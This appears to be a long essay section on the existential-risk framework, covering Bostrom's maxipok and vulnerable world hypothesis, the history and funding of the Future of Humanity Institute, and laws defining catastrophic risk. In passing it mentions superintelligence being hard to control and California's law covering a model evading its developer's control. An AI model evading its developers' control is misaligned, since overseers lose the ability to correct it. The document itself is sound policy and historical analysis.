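Bostrom anticipated some of this when he wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this assumption Dichotomy and considers possible reasons to believe it. One is that any reasonably good civilisation will drift towards the best one, but a permanent dictator might learn what is good and not care. Another is that value has an upper limit, low enough for most surviving civilisations to come near it. But suffering does not seem to have a similar limit, so bad futures could still differ enormously.

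Dichotomy might also hold if the best use of resources were a thousand times better than any ordinary use, since everything else would then be nearly worthless by comparison. The paper takes no position on whether it is. It adds that rival groups might divide up space, in which case the value of the future would depend on the share that went to groups with better aims.

The paper argues that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by making exact copies of itself, and that settlers might hold a star system permanently if distance made defence easier than attack. These possibilities answer another defence of maxipok, that the effects of anything short of catastrophe fade in the long run. According to the paper, lasting lock-in of this kind is at least as likely this century as extinction. It therefore recommends working on any issue where decisions could change the expected value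 of the future by at least 0.1 per cent, such as the legal rights of digital minds. Its practical suggestions include requiring explicit renewal of major treaties.

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum raised objections in the comments on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper. One pointed out that a rule of thumb can't be false and should be judged by how often it leads to good choices, compared with other rules people might realistically follow. The same reader proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy: most ways of locking in a worse future would leave less than a tenth of the possible value, so they would count as existential catastrophes. Another reader thought the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent.

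The world government example shows that maxipok, like any rule of thumb, sometimes gives the wrong answer. How often it does so depends on how large a loss counts as an existential catastrophe. If the threshold is half the future's value, one of those Greaves would accept, smaller losses don't count under maxipok. But the alternative, maximising expected value, requires an estimate of K, and nobody can say whether a given constitution would make the next million years 5 per cent better or 5 per cent worse. Maxipok works well for asteroid surveys, which affect little besides survival, but poorly for actions that would also reshape society.

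### What Bostrom recommended in 2002

Bostrom's recommendations were tentative. He wanted more research on the risks and more public awareness, so that people could debate what to do. He also wanted countries to share the cost of protection fairly, but he doubted that treaties could get every country to join. Paying reluctant countries to join might fail, since a country that expects payment has a reason to hold out for more.

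Some of the lesser risks seemed cheap to reduce. Governments could give more money to asteroid searches. They could also appoint a public watchdog with the power to order reviews of hazardous physics experiments, instead of relying on scientists with a personal stake in going ahead. At Brookhaven, for example, the laboratory's own director had asked for the safety report on its collider. Bostrom recommended disease monitoring, medicine stockpiles and quarantine rehearsals to protect against pandemics. These would also help with ordinary epidemics, and he thought they were probably worth the money even ignoring the risk of extinction. A government could therefore adopt them without settling the disputed probabilities.

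Bostrom's most controversial recommendation was to keep pre-emptive force available as a last resort. In his example, a laboratory has just built an assembler, a machine that can make a wide range of structures, atom by atom, from a design and some chemicals. Plans for destructive replicators are already on the internet, defences against them are much harder to build, and other laboratories will soon have assemblers too. Bostrom argued that states would have to restrict the technology until defences were ready. They should try persuasion first, then pressure, and finally force against any country that refused to cooperate.

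He held that developing the technology without adequate regulation would be an act of aggression and endanger the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. He thought the intervention should go no further than necessary, and that the attackers might owe compensation to the other country's people. He wanted the public to consider the case in advance because democracies find it hard to act before a danger is visible, and this one might not be visible until the catastrophe itself.

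The conclusion is persuasive in the case he describes, but he leaves out most of the doubts a real government would have. He assumes that attack is easy, defence is hard and other laboratories are close behind. A government would have to estimate all of this for a technology that nobody had yet used, and if it was wrong, it would start a needless war. If the other country had nuclear weapons, the strike could itself create an existential risk.

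### Differential technological development

Bostrom expected someone to develop almost any technology with large commercial potential, especially if it needed no rare materials or big factories. An imperfect ban can work for ozone-destroying chemicals, because a little cheating does little harm, but not for a machine that copies itself in the wild, because a single breach could be fatal.

People have more influence over when technologies arrive, and in what order. Differential technological development means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that defences arrive first. In biology, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective equipment and sensors while delaying weapons and the means of spreading them. Bostrom considered a technology neutral if it helps attack and defence equally, unless "countries we identify as responsible" develop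 it and so increase their lead over potential enemies. Governments are unlikely to agree on which countries those are.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) advises scientists not to work on separating uranium isotopes with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for easier bomb-making. It also advises them to be cautious about speeding up the development of DNA synthesis machines. Bostrom argues that the order in which technologies arrive matters even if people will eventually develop all of them, since a shorter gap between a weapon and its defence leaves less time for disaster. But choosing the order cannot solve the problem if destruction remains permanently easier than protection.

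In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, then at the Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk respectively, doubt that anyone could carry out such a policy. They ask how researchers could know, years or decades ahead, which technologies will turn out to be dangerous. They also see no reason to think that adjusting the speed of many connected technologies worldwide would be easier than banning some of them. Their example of successful restraint is weather modification. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, but a 1976 convention against such methods seems to have curtailed further research.

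Cremer and Kemp are right that bans deserve a proper comparison with differential development. Their example, weather modification in war, is less helpful for technologies that a small team could build, because it was a project for governments, and there were few governments to monitor. The two policies also overlap, since Bostrom counts strengthening the international convention against biological weapons, which is a ban, as differential development.

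### Whether to hurry superintelligence

In 2002 Bostrom thought superintelligence was one of the technologies most worth speeding up. It was dangerous, but he believed humanity would have to face that danger eventually, and a superintelligence could help with other dangers. It could advise on policy and shorten the period between the invention of destructive nanomachines and the development of defences against them. Developing nanotechnology first, however, would do little to make superintelligence safer.

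Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose nanotechnology has a 20 per cent chance of destroying humanity if it arrives first, but only a 2 per cent chance if a superintelligence is there to help. Superintelligence itself has a 10 per cent chance of doing so whenever it arrives. The chances of surviving both are:

Superintelligence first: 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.88

Nanotechnology first: 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72

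The weak point is the assumption that the risk from superintelligence doesn't depend on timing. If hurrying leaves less time for safety research and raises that risk to 30 per cent, the first figure falls to 0.70 × 0.98, or 0.69, and waiting becomes better. Bostrom allowed one exception, that nanotechnology might be worth having first if copying human minds into computers turned out to be the better route to superintelligence.

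His 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence also often favours speed, but for the sake of people alive now, who will otherwise die of old age. Bostrom compares the decision to risky surgery for a fatal condition. On many assumptions the best plan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth": reaching artificial general intelligence quickly, then pausing briefly before full deployment. This can mean accepting a higher risk of extinction in return for longer lives, a trade that maxipok rules out. In a note on the online version, Bostrom says he had also planned to analyse timing from the standpoint of minimising existential risk, but left this out because the text was already long.

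Critics have paid more attention to the conclusion than to its limits. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A reader on the forum LessWrong expected people to quote the paper in favour of speed despite its caveats. Bostrom replied that the paper's moral standpoint is not his overall view but might deserve a place in a "moral parliament", a way of weighing several ethical views in one decision.

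Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) describes a striking change in Bostrom's position since his cautious 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His position differs less from the 2002 paper, where he already wanted superintelligence early, although he then justified it by the safety of humanity as a whole.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* considers what would happen if a devastating technology arrived before any defence. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are harmful or mixed, and a black ball is one that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided a black ball so far by luck rather than by being especially careful.

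As an example, he imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found a way to make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could hardly persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. If the government banned nuclear physics, expelled students would wonder what the danger was, and some would work it out.

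The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. This threshold is lower than the one for existential catastrophe. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

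| How the world is vulnerable | Bostrom's example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals can easily cause mass destruction | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Surveillance and policing that stop nearly every attempt |
| Powerful states gain by attacking | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation | A global authority able to enforce disarmament |
| Many people profit from small harms that add up | Global warming of 15 or 20°C | A global authority able to make every state limit emissions |
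| A technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into strange matter | More caution, provided less careful people don't follow |

Changing people's motives would do little against destructive individuals. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass destruction, there would be about 8,000 of them worldwide. Nobody knows how many it would take to devastate civilisation, because that depends on how powerful the technology is. If the number needed could lie anywhere across four powers of ten, with each power equally likely, halving the number of willing attackers lowers the chance of devastation by only

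log₁₀(2) / 4 ≈ 0.075

or 7.5 percentage points. Bostrom gives a similar figure of 5 or 10 per cent.

Bostrom therefore turns to surveillance, describing an extreme version called the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He also mentions locking people up in advance if unreliable signs suggest a chance above 1 per cent that they will try to destroy a city. He expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

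Such a system would take years to build, and the danger could come with only days or hours of warning, so it might be too late to start once the danger appeared. Bostrom considers building the system early and leaving it mostly unused. He accepts that this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", and suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone can use it. A world government would carry a similar danger, since a bad one might never permit an alternative.

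Bostrom says his argument gives a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance but does not settle whether they are desirable overall. He would start with narrower measures, such as requiring background checks in some biological laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone else. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance.

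Maxipok does not automatically favour the Panopticon. If surveillance cut the risk of extinction from an engineered virus from 5 to 1 per cent, but raised the risk of a permanent dictatorship from 1 to 6 per cent, the total existential risk would rise. Bostrom deliberately says almost nothing about the disadvantages of surveillance, so a government can't work out from his paper whether surveillance would raise or lower the total risk.

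### Extreme measures and who decides

Cremer and Kemp are not satisfied by these caveats. They think the paper shows that Bostrom is willing to consider, and even justify, measures that people would normally find unconscionable. They do not accept that it is just a thought experiment, because it appeared in a policy journal and Bostrom promoted the idea in a TED talk with over 2.5 million views. Torres has gone further in essays published since 2021, arguing that belief in an almost infinitely valuable future could lead people to excuse terrible acts for its sake, as utopian movements have done before.

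Cremer and Kemp argue that trying to reduce one risk can create new ones, which climate scientists already include in their assessments. For example, spraying particles into the stratosphere could cool the planet, but if a war stopped the spraying for long enough, the warming it had prevented would happen very quickly.

Cremer and Kemp also object to who makes these judgements. They describe the dominant way of studying existential risk as the "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Few people hold all three views. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, and only some consequentialists are total utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of transhumanists, 90 per cent of respondents were men. In a later version of *Democratising Risk* (2024), Cremer and Kemp add that the approach suits elites who are contributing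 to the danger.

Ord's *The Precipice* proposes making humanity safe first and then taking time for a "Long Reflection" on what to do with the future. Cremer and Kemp reply that people can't tell what threatens humanity's potential until they have some idea of what that potential is. They would study extinction separately from the ethics of different futures and let a much wider public decide which risks are worth taking.

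Defenders of the field reply that many moral views support protecting the future, so people can accept the main conclusions without being transhumanists. Cremer and Kemp largely accept this for extinction, and their objection is strongest for outcomes such as stagnation. Defenders also argue that a small community may reasonably specialise in a neglected problem while other people work on theirs. This is a good defence of the research, but it doesn't justify a surveillance system or a pre-emptive war, which everyone else would have to live with.

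Bostrom's argument has a kind of democratic limit, because it supports preventive policing only against acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. The limit is weak, since a system able to stop those acts could also stop a protest. He also allows that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would be enough for one dominant superpower to impose its solution on everyone else in an emergency.

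The bans that Cremer and Kemp prefer face some of the same problems. If one person could build a weapon at home, a ban on it would need intrusive policing or a lot of luck to work. Public deliberation is also limited, because future generations can't take part. The Americans surveyed by Coleman and colleagues set a high threshold for making extinction prevention society's top priority, and people not yet born might well have chosen a lower one.

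## How the framework changed institutions, funding and research

Twenty years after Bostrom's 2002 paper, the term "existential risk" appeared in the names of university centres, the plans of large donors and the text of an American law. It is hard to say how much of this the framework caused, because people had worried about the end of the world, and acted on that worry, long before the framework existed.

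### Judging a claim of influence

Dates can show that the framework did not cause a particular change. Beard and Bronson recount that the Pugwash Conferences did background work for the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests, the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, all of which came before Bostrom was born in 1973. But published dates need checking. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, date the founding of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) to 2003 instead of 2005, although Ó hÉigeartaigh had been its administrator.

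In *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025), Jehn, Engler and colleagues found 3,437 works in a large database that mention existential or global catastrophic risk. The yearly number rose from about 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Many of these works mention the idea only in passing, and some use "existential risk" for something else, such as the danger an illness poses to a patient.

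Jehn and colleagues report that the field's founding texts directly inspired research on feeding the world after a global disaster. Jehn works for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a non-profit devoted to that problem, and so has inside knowledge of where the idea came from but may also have reason to exaggerate. Funding shows that a donor believed in the work, but not whether it succeeded.

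An analyst also has to ask what would have happened without the framework. Research on nuclear winter influenced the arms negotiations of the 1980s without any general theory of existential risk. According to Beard and Bronson, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told Ronald Reagan that Carl Sagan had been a major influence on ending proliferation. The framework therefore deserves credit only for what people would otherwise have done later, differently or not at all.

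### The Future of Humanity Institute

FHI passes this test fairly easily, because almost no other funder would have paid for it. Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) notes that academic funders prefer subjects with a track record and a clear home discipline, and FHI had neither. Its money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who thought the twenty-first century would make or break humanity.

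In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough 2025) repeats a legend at FHI that the university seated Bostrom next to Martin at a dinner for donors. Bostrom remembers no single turning point, and he had also made his case to the university's development office. FHI received £1.3 million from Martin's new school at Oxford between 2006 and 2012, less than 2 per cent of the gift.

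That was enough to employ a director and three researchers for an initial three years. They could not spend all their time on existential risk. Their first big project, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008, was on the ethics of human enhancement. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers, some mainly to meet the terms of its grants. A staff member complained at the time that seeking academic funding forced researchers into less relevant work, which might put off the private donors who could have freed them from it.

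In 2008 FHI held a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford, and Bostrom and Ćirković published the volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Sandberg considers the conference a milestone because it brought together people who had been working separately on different dangers. AI was only one of several topics. According to Jehn and colleagues, hardly anyone used the phrase "global catastrophic risk" before the volume came out, which makes the book's effect easier to trace than that of most books.

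Money remained tight for years. From 2013 to 2016 the reinsurance company Amlin paid FHI £0.9 million to study the risk that insurers who rely on the same few catastrophe models could all make the same mistake. The project produced a scoring system for this risk, but Sandberg admits the work was not a natural fit for the institute.

FHI received about £4 million up to 2016, around 60 per cent of it from Martin's school, 20 per cent from Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, the second grant being about three times the total up to 2016. FHI grew to around 40 staff, but the faculty's limits on hiring left much of the grant unspent.

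### Why Oxford closed it

FHI was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Staff joked about a unit called the Oxford, equal to 308 emails, the number it once took to get a small grant paid into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes a COVID-19 forecasting project whose team wanted to cover the whole world. A donor offered to pay for the expansion, but it never happened because accepting the money through the university proved too difficult.

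Other people put more of the blame on FHI. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that in his time it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The Global Priorities Institute, which was in the same faculty and also studied the long-run future, outlasted FHI. Ough thinks it helped that the institute's work looked more like ordinary academic research.

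In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for a racist email he had sent to the Extropians list in 1996. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, then told him that it did not consider him a racist and accepted that his apology was sincere. Bostrom told Ough that the university had said the email had nothing to do with FHI's closure. In its public statement, Oxford said only that it had considered how best to organise its research, and recognised FHI's "important contribution to this emerging field".

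Sandberg's own list of FHI's failures partly supports the critics. He writes that FHI put too little effort into university politics, misjudged how other departments would interpret its messages, and kept its informal structure after outgrowing it. He counts among its successes that it was willing to work on subjects before they were fashionable and tended to pass them on once other people took an interest. Passing subjects on may be why the closure damaged the field less than it would have ten years earlier. FHI's largest team, which worked on AI governance, had already left the university in 2021 and become an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI.

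### How AI became the main priority

Badly programmed superintelligence came only fourth in Bostrom's 2002 ranking. FHI members discussed AI from the start, but it was not a core part of their academic research. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk in general, and the chapter on AI kept growing until it replaced the rest. It became the bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014), in which he argued that a machine much cleverer than people would be very hard to control.

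FHI turned to AI while Bostrom was writing the book. It held its first conference devoted to AI in January 2011, where Bostrom circulated an early manuscript and Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the new company DeepMind, gave a talk. Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey joined as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. This was years before Open Philanthropy's grants, so the grants can't have caused the shift, though they do explain why the work grew so large.

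Yudkowsky had founded an institute to work on AI risk before FHI existed, and Sandberg says that FHI "formalized many discussions" already under way among people interested in AI safety. FHI turned those discussions into papers and books that academics and executives would read. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised *Superintelligence*, and Sam Altman, who later ran OpenAI, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the subject. The book reached people who went on to build AI, but their praise does not show that they built it more safely.

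Effective altruists gave the shift a more general justification. Open Philanthropy compares problems by their importance, neglectedness and tractability, meaning how much harm they do, how few resources they receive and how much progress extra work would bring. In one common version of the method, these become three factors that multiply to give the value of an extra dollar:

(good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ dollar)

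The first factor measures importance, the second tractability and the third neglectedness. In an invented example, hazard A is twice as important as hazard B and equally tractable, but the world spends $10 billion a year on A and only $10 million on B. An extra million dollars raises spending on A by 0.01 per cent and spending on B by 10 per cent. The million therefore does 500 times as much good if it goes to B rather than A.

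A funder who considers how neglected a risk is can put AI first without believing it is the most likely cause of extinction. According to Beard and Torres, many effective altruists chose AI over climate change and nuclear weapons partly because far fewer people were working on it. They turned to engineered pandemics for a similar reason.

The argument for working on a neglected problem weakens as more money and people go to it. If spending on B rises to $1 billion a year, an extra million there does only 5 times as much good as it would on A. Someone who chose AI in 2015 because hardly anyone worked on it has to redo the calculation today. The problem may also have become more important, since AI is now far more capable, so the answer may not change.

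### Where the money went

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger says that the organisation "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" from 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. This is a funder's account of its own record, but the dates support it, and Berger acknowledges that he at first doubted AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought.

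The available totals show how AI compares with the foundation's other causes. Longterm Wiki quotes the first two figures from an analysis on the forum LessWrong, and the last figure comes from a newsletter by Klemin.

| Cause | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 2017–2024 | about $336 million |
| All causes | 2017–2024 | about $2.8 billion |
| Technical AI safety only | 2024 | $46 million |
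| Technical AI safety only | 2025 | $157 million |
| All causes | 2025 | over $1 billion |
| Extra commitment to GiveWell, which recommends charities, mainly in global health | 2026 | $175 million |

AI safety received about 12 per cent of the total up to 2024. In 2025 technical AI safety research made up about 15 per cent, not counting grants for AI governance. AI is a large and fast-growing cause, but most of the money still goes elsewhere. The $175 million for GiveWell counts against the criticism that fear of extinction has taken over effective altruist giving.

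Within existential risk, however, AI is so dominant that other work can appear under its heading. The grants that Open Philanthropy listed under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" include $2.32 million to Global Shield for advocacy on global catastrophic risks in general. The list also includes $5.4 million for an AI governance initiative at Oxford, which had closed FHI, and $3.0 million for the Centre for the Governance of AI.

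Some of the early grants were small, speculative ones to students. In 2019 the foundation gave $250,000 to a side project of people connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a summer programme to prepare engineers for AI safety work. Its first cohort had five fellows. The programme, now called MATS, takes around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in the field. The framework clearly helped create this workforce, though some of those people would presumably have entered the field anyway once chatbots became famous.

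Researchers also moved into funding. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who used fossils to estimate the natural extinction rate while at FHI, has worked at the foundation since 2019 and runs its programme on biosecurity and pandemics.

### Cambridge and elsewhere

Other groups followed FHI. Seth Baum founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) opened in Cambridge in 2012, and the Future of Life Institute began in the United States in 2014.

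FHI had a clear influence on CSER, as Ó hÉigeartaigh left Oxford to become CSER's founding executive director. But Cambridge's interest in the subject also came from Martin Rees, a co-founder of CSER, who wrote *Our Final Hour* before FHI existed. CSER soon differed from FHI in style, hiring ecologists, lawyers and disaster specialists and taking more interest in how societies fail. The Future of Life Institute concentrated on bringing people together. It organised meetings on AI in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in 2017, and its first round of research grants gave $1.8 million to people at FHI.

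Some organisations in the field did not shift their focus to superintelligence. The Global Challenges Foundation, founded in 2012, still publishes a broad list of dangers. Its 2026 report, as summarised by the World Academy of Art and Science, covers climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, asteroids and the use of AI in military decisions.

### Three waves of research

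Beard and Torres sort this history into three waves, each a set of ideas and methods rather than a generation of people. The first began with Bostrom's 2002 paper and combined transhumanism with total utilitarianism. Researchers asked what might stop humanity from reaching a vast, technologically advanced future, and traced each danger from its cause to the catastrophe. Beard and Torres think this limited the field's appeal, since most people don't share that ambition.

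The second wave came after 2009 with effective altruism, which people could join without being transhumanists. Its members wanted to do as much good as possible, relied on expected value and subjective probability, and concluded that the long-run future mattered most. They also brought in money and recruits. A minority used the same methods but focused on "s-risks", futures that contain more suffering than has ever existed. They thought it a mistake to concentrate on survival, because a technologically mature civilization could produce such a future without extinction or collapse.

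The third wave treats a catastrophe as the failure of a complex system instead of the result of a single event. In an early example from 2014, Baum and the earth-system modeller Itsuki Handoh started from "planetary boundaries", proposed limits on how far people can safely alter the climate, the oceans and other natural systems. Crossing a boundary need not be a disaster if societies can adapt, so they looked for the point at which the chance that humanity could not adapt rises from almost zero to near certainty. The classifications by Avin, Liu and their colleagues also belong to this wave.

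Researchers in the third wave share no single ethical theory and use looser definitions. The philosopher Adrian Currie describes an existential risk as "a threat to some thing's existence", where the thing might be a species or a culture. This makes it easier for an ecologist or a disaster planner to take part, but harder to compare results.

The waves overlap a good deal. Beard and Torres put the three layers of defence in the third wave, although two of the three people who proposed them, Cotton-Barratt and Sandberg, were long-standing members of FHI. Beard and Torres also discuss Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis under the third wave, but note that it keeps the older focus on hazards. They acknowledge that many scholars have moved between waves without noticing much change in their own views.

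The study by Jehn and colleagues offers a partial check. It groups documents by how many references they share, on the assumption that people working on the same problem cite the same works. The ten resulting clusters mostly follow subjects such as AI, climate change, pandemics and food security. Foundational texts and work on governance made up most of the literature before 2010, and the food cluster began only in 2015. This fits the account that the field started with philosophy and then broadened. It gives less support to the idea of three distinct schools, because each should have cited different works and formed its own cluster, and only the transhumanists clearly did.

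### Reports and laws

Governments began to use the concept in the 2010s. The British government's chief scientific adviser included a chapter on existential risk in an annual report in 2014, and Finland's foreign ministry helped organise a workshop that led to a 2017 report on the diplomacy of existential risk. Ord wrote about the subject for the United Nations' *Human Development Report* in 2020. The following year Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted Ord in a speech to the UN General Assembly.

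These examples show access more than influence. Beckstead and Ord wrote the 2014 chapter themselves, FHI staff contributed to the Finnish report, and a speech does not commit a government to act. There is somewhat better evidence from the British parliament, where people who had written a paper on representing future generations launched a cross-party group on the subject in January 2018. They had presented their proposal to researchers at Cambridge, so the group's origin is clear, but groups of this kind cannot make law.

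The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction has also taken an interest. In their 2025 review, *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, CSER researchers Sundaram and Mani thank staff there for their support.

The clearest legal success is the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which Congress passed as part of a large defence bill. It requires the Department of Homeland Security to assess catastrophic risks over the next 30 years and to plan for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe. The first assessment, by RAND (2024), covers nuclear war, pandemics, AI, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. Bostrom left supervolcanoes off his 2002 list, but they fit better in a law that also covers disasters humanity would survive.

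Laws on AI also refer to catastrophes, but define them very differently from Bostrom.

| Definition | What counts | Is lost potential enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk, Bostrom 2013 | Premature extinction, or the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for desirable development | Yes |
| Existential risk, US Act of 2022 | An outcome that would result in human extinction | No |
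| Global catastrophic risk, US Act of 2022 | Events that would significantly harm human civilisation or set it back worldwide | Not mentioned |
| Catastrophic risk, California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Over 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | No |
| Systemic risk, EU AI Act of 2024 | Significant effects on the EU market, including through harm to health, safety, rights or society that can spread widely | Not mentioned |

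New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law. The version the legislature first passed applied to harms that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion of damage.

The world's population is about 160 million times California's threshold of 50 people. Legislators have good reasons to set it so low. A court can count deaths and add up damage, but it could hardly rule on whether a company had reduced humanity's potential. A low threshold can also help against much larger disasters, because an engineered disease that would kill billions would reach 50 deaths first.

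The approach works less well for catastrophes without victims of that kind. An AI-run dictatorship that kept its subjects healthy might never meet California's test. The slow loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe would not meet it either, because the law requires a single incident. The American act uses the term "existential risk" but keeps only the extinction half of Bostrom's definition, as many writers had done before.

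These definitions also make it hard to tell how much the framework influenced the AI laws. Ordinary concern for public safety could justify a threshold of 50 deaths. California's law applies only to certain kinds of incident, and one of them, a model evading the control of its developer or user, points more clearly to the debate about superintelligence. Politicians would have been less likely to think of such an incident in 2010.

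Even the field's main funder, Coefficient Giving, has moved away from defining risks by the loss of humanity's potential. It defines a global catastrophic risk by how badly it could hurt people worldwide, whether or not they could recover, and gives the example of a pandemic that wrecks the world economy.

### What the focus left out

Critics argue that the framework led researchers to study the wrong dangers. In Beard and Torres's summary, the lawyer and philosopher Karin Kuhlemann distinguishes "sexy" from "unsexy" risks. Sexy risks, such as asteroids and superintelligence, strike suddenly, fit neatly into one or two disciplines and appeal to our pride in human ingenuity. Unsexy risks, such as soil erosion, overfishing and shortages of fresh water, build up slowly and come from ordinary behaviour, so each generation comes to see the damage as normal.

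Kuhlemann would also judge a catastrophe by the harm it does to living people, which makes the distinction between extinction and lesser disasters much less important. Someone who accepts that has good reason to spend more on soil and water. Kuhlemann's list also includes overpopulation, but falling birth rates make that concern less convincing.

Other critics think focusing on sudden catastrophes is a mistake even for someone who cares only about extinction. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite research suggesting that some past mass extinctions happened because ecosystems had already lost their resilience when an asteroid hit or a volcano erupted. The ecologists Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza argue that the greatest environmental danger comes from feedbacks that nobody yet understands. If they are right, a list of known hazards will not include that danger.

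Critics make a similar complaint about AI. In a discussion of the Human Brain Project, a European research programme, Christine Aicardi and colleagues wrote in 2018 that speculation about general AI was premature and distracted people from the effects of simpler systems. Their concern about simpler systems is still reasonable, but their claim that the speculation was premature now looks mistaken. Beard and Torres, writing about the field up to 2020, likewise favoured urgent and unavoidable problems such as climate change over dangers that were "further off, speculative and avoidable". How urgent a danger looks depends on forecasts of technology, and most forecasters have since turned out to have underestimated how fast AI would advance.

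Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh reply that studying one kind of risk need not take away from studying another, because a thriving field has room for both. But the field is small, publishing about 150 documents a year, and the pandemic suggests that work on one risk can displace work on others, at least in the short run. Jehn and colleagues found that in 2020 the number of new documents on pandemics rose, while the number in every other cluster fell or stayed flat and the total fell. They suspect that researchers dropped other subjects to work on COVID-19.

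The literature does cover the environment, however. In the same study, climate change has its own cluster, which shares about as many references with the foundational texts as AI does. Jehn and colleagues are more concerned that most of the research comes from the United States and Britain, that women are badly under-represented, and that a small group of authors writes many of the papers.

Dependence on a few donors may also have discouraged criticism. Beard and Torres suggest that some researchers kept quiet about their doubts for fear that funding would go elsewhere. Cremer and Kemp published their criticism of the dominant approach, which they described as techno-utopian, while working at the two best-known institutes. Their example shows that open criticism was possible, but it doesn't show how many people decided against it.
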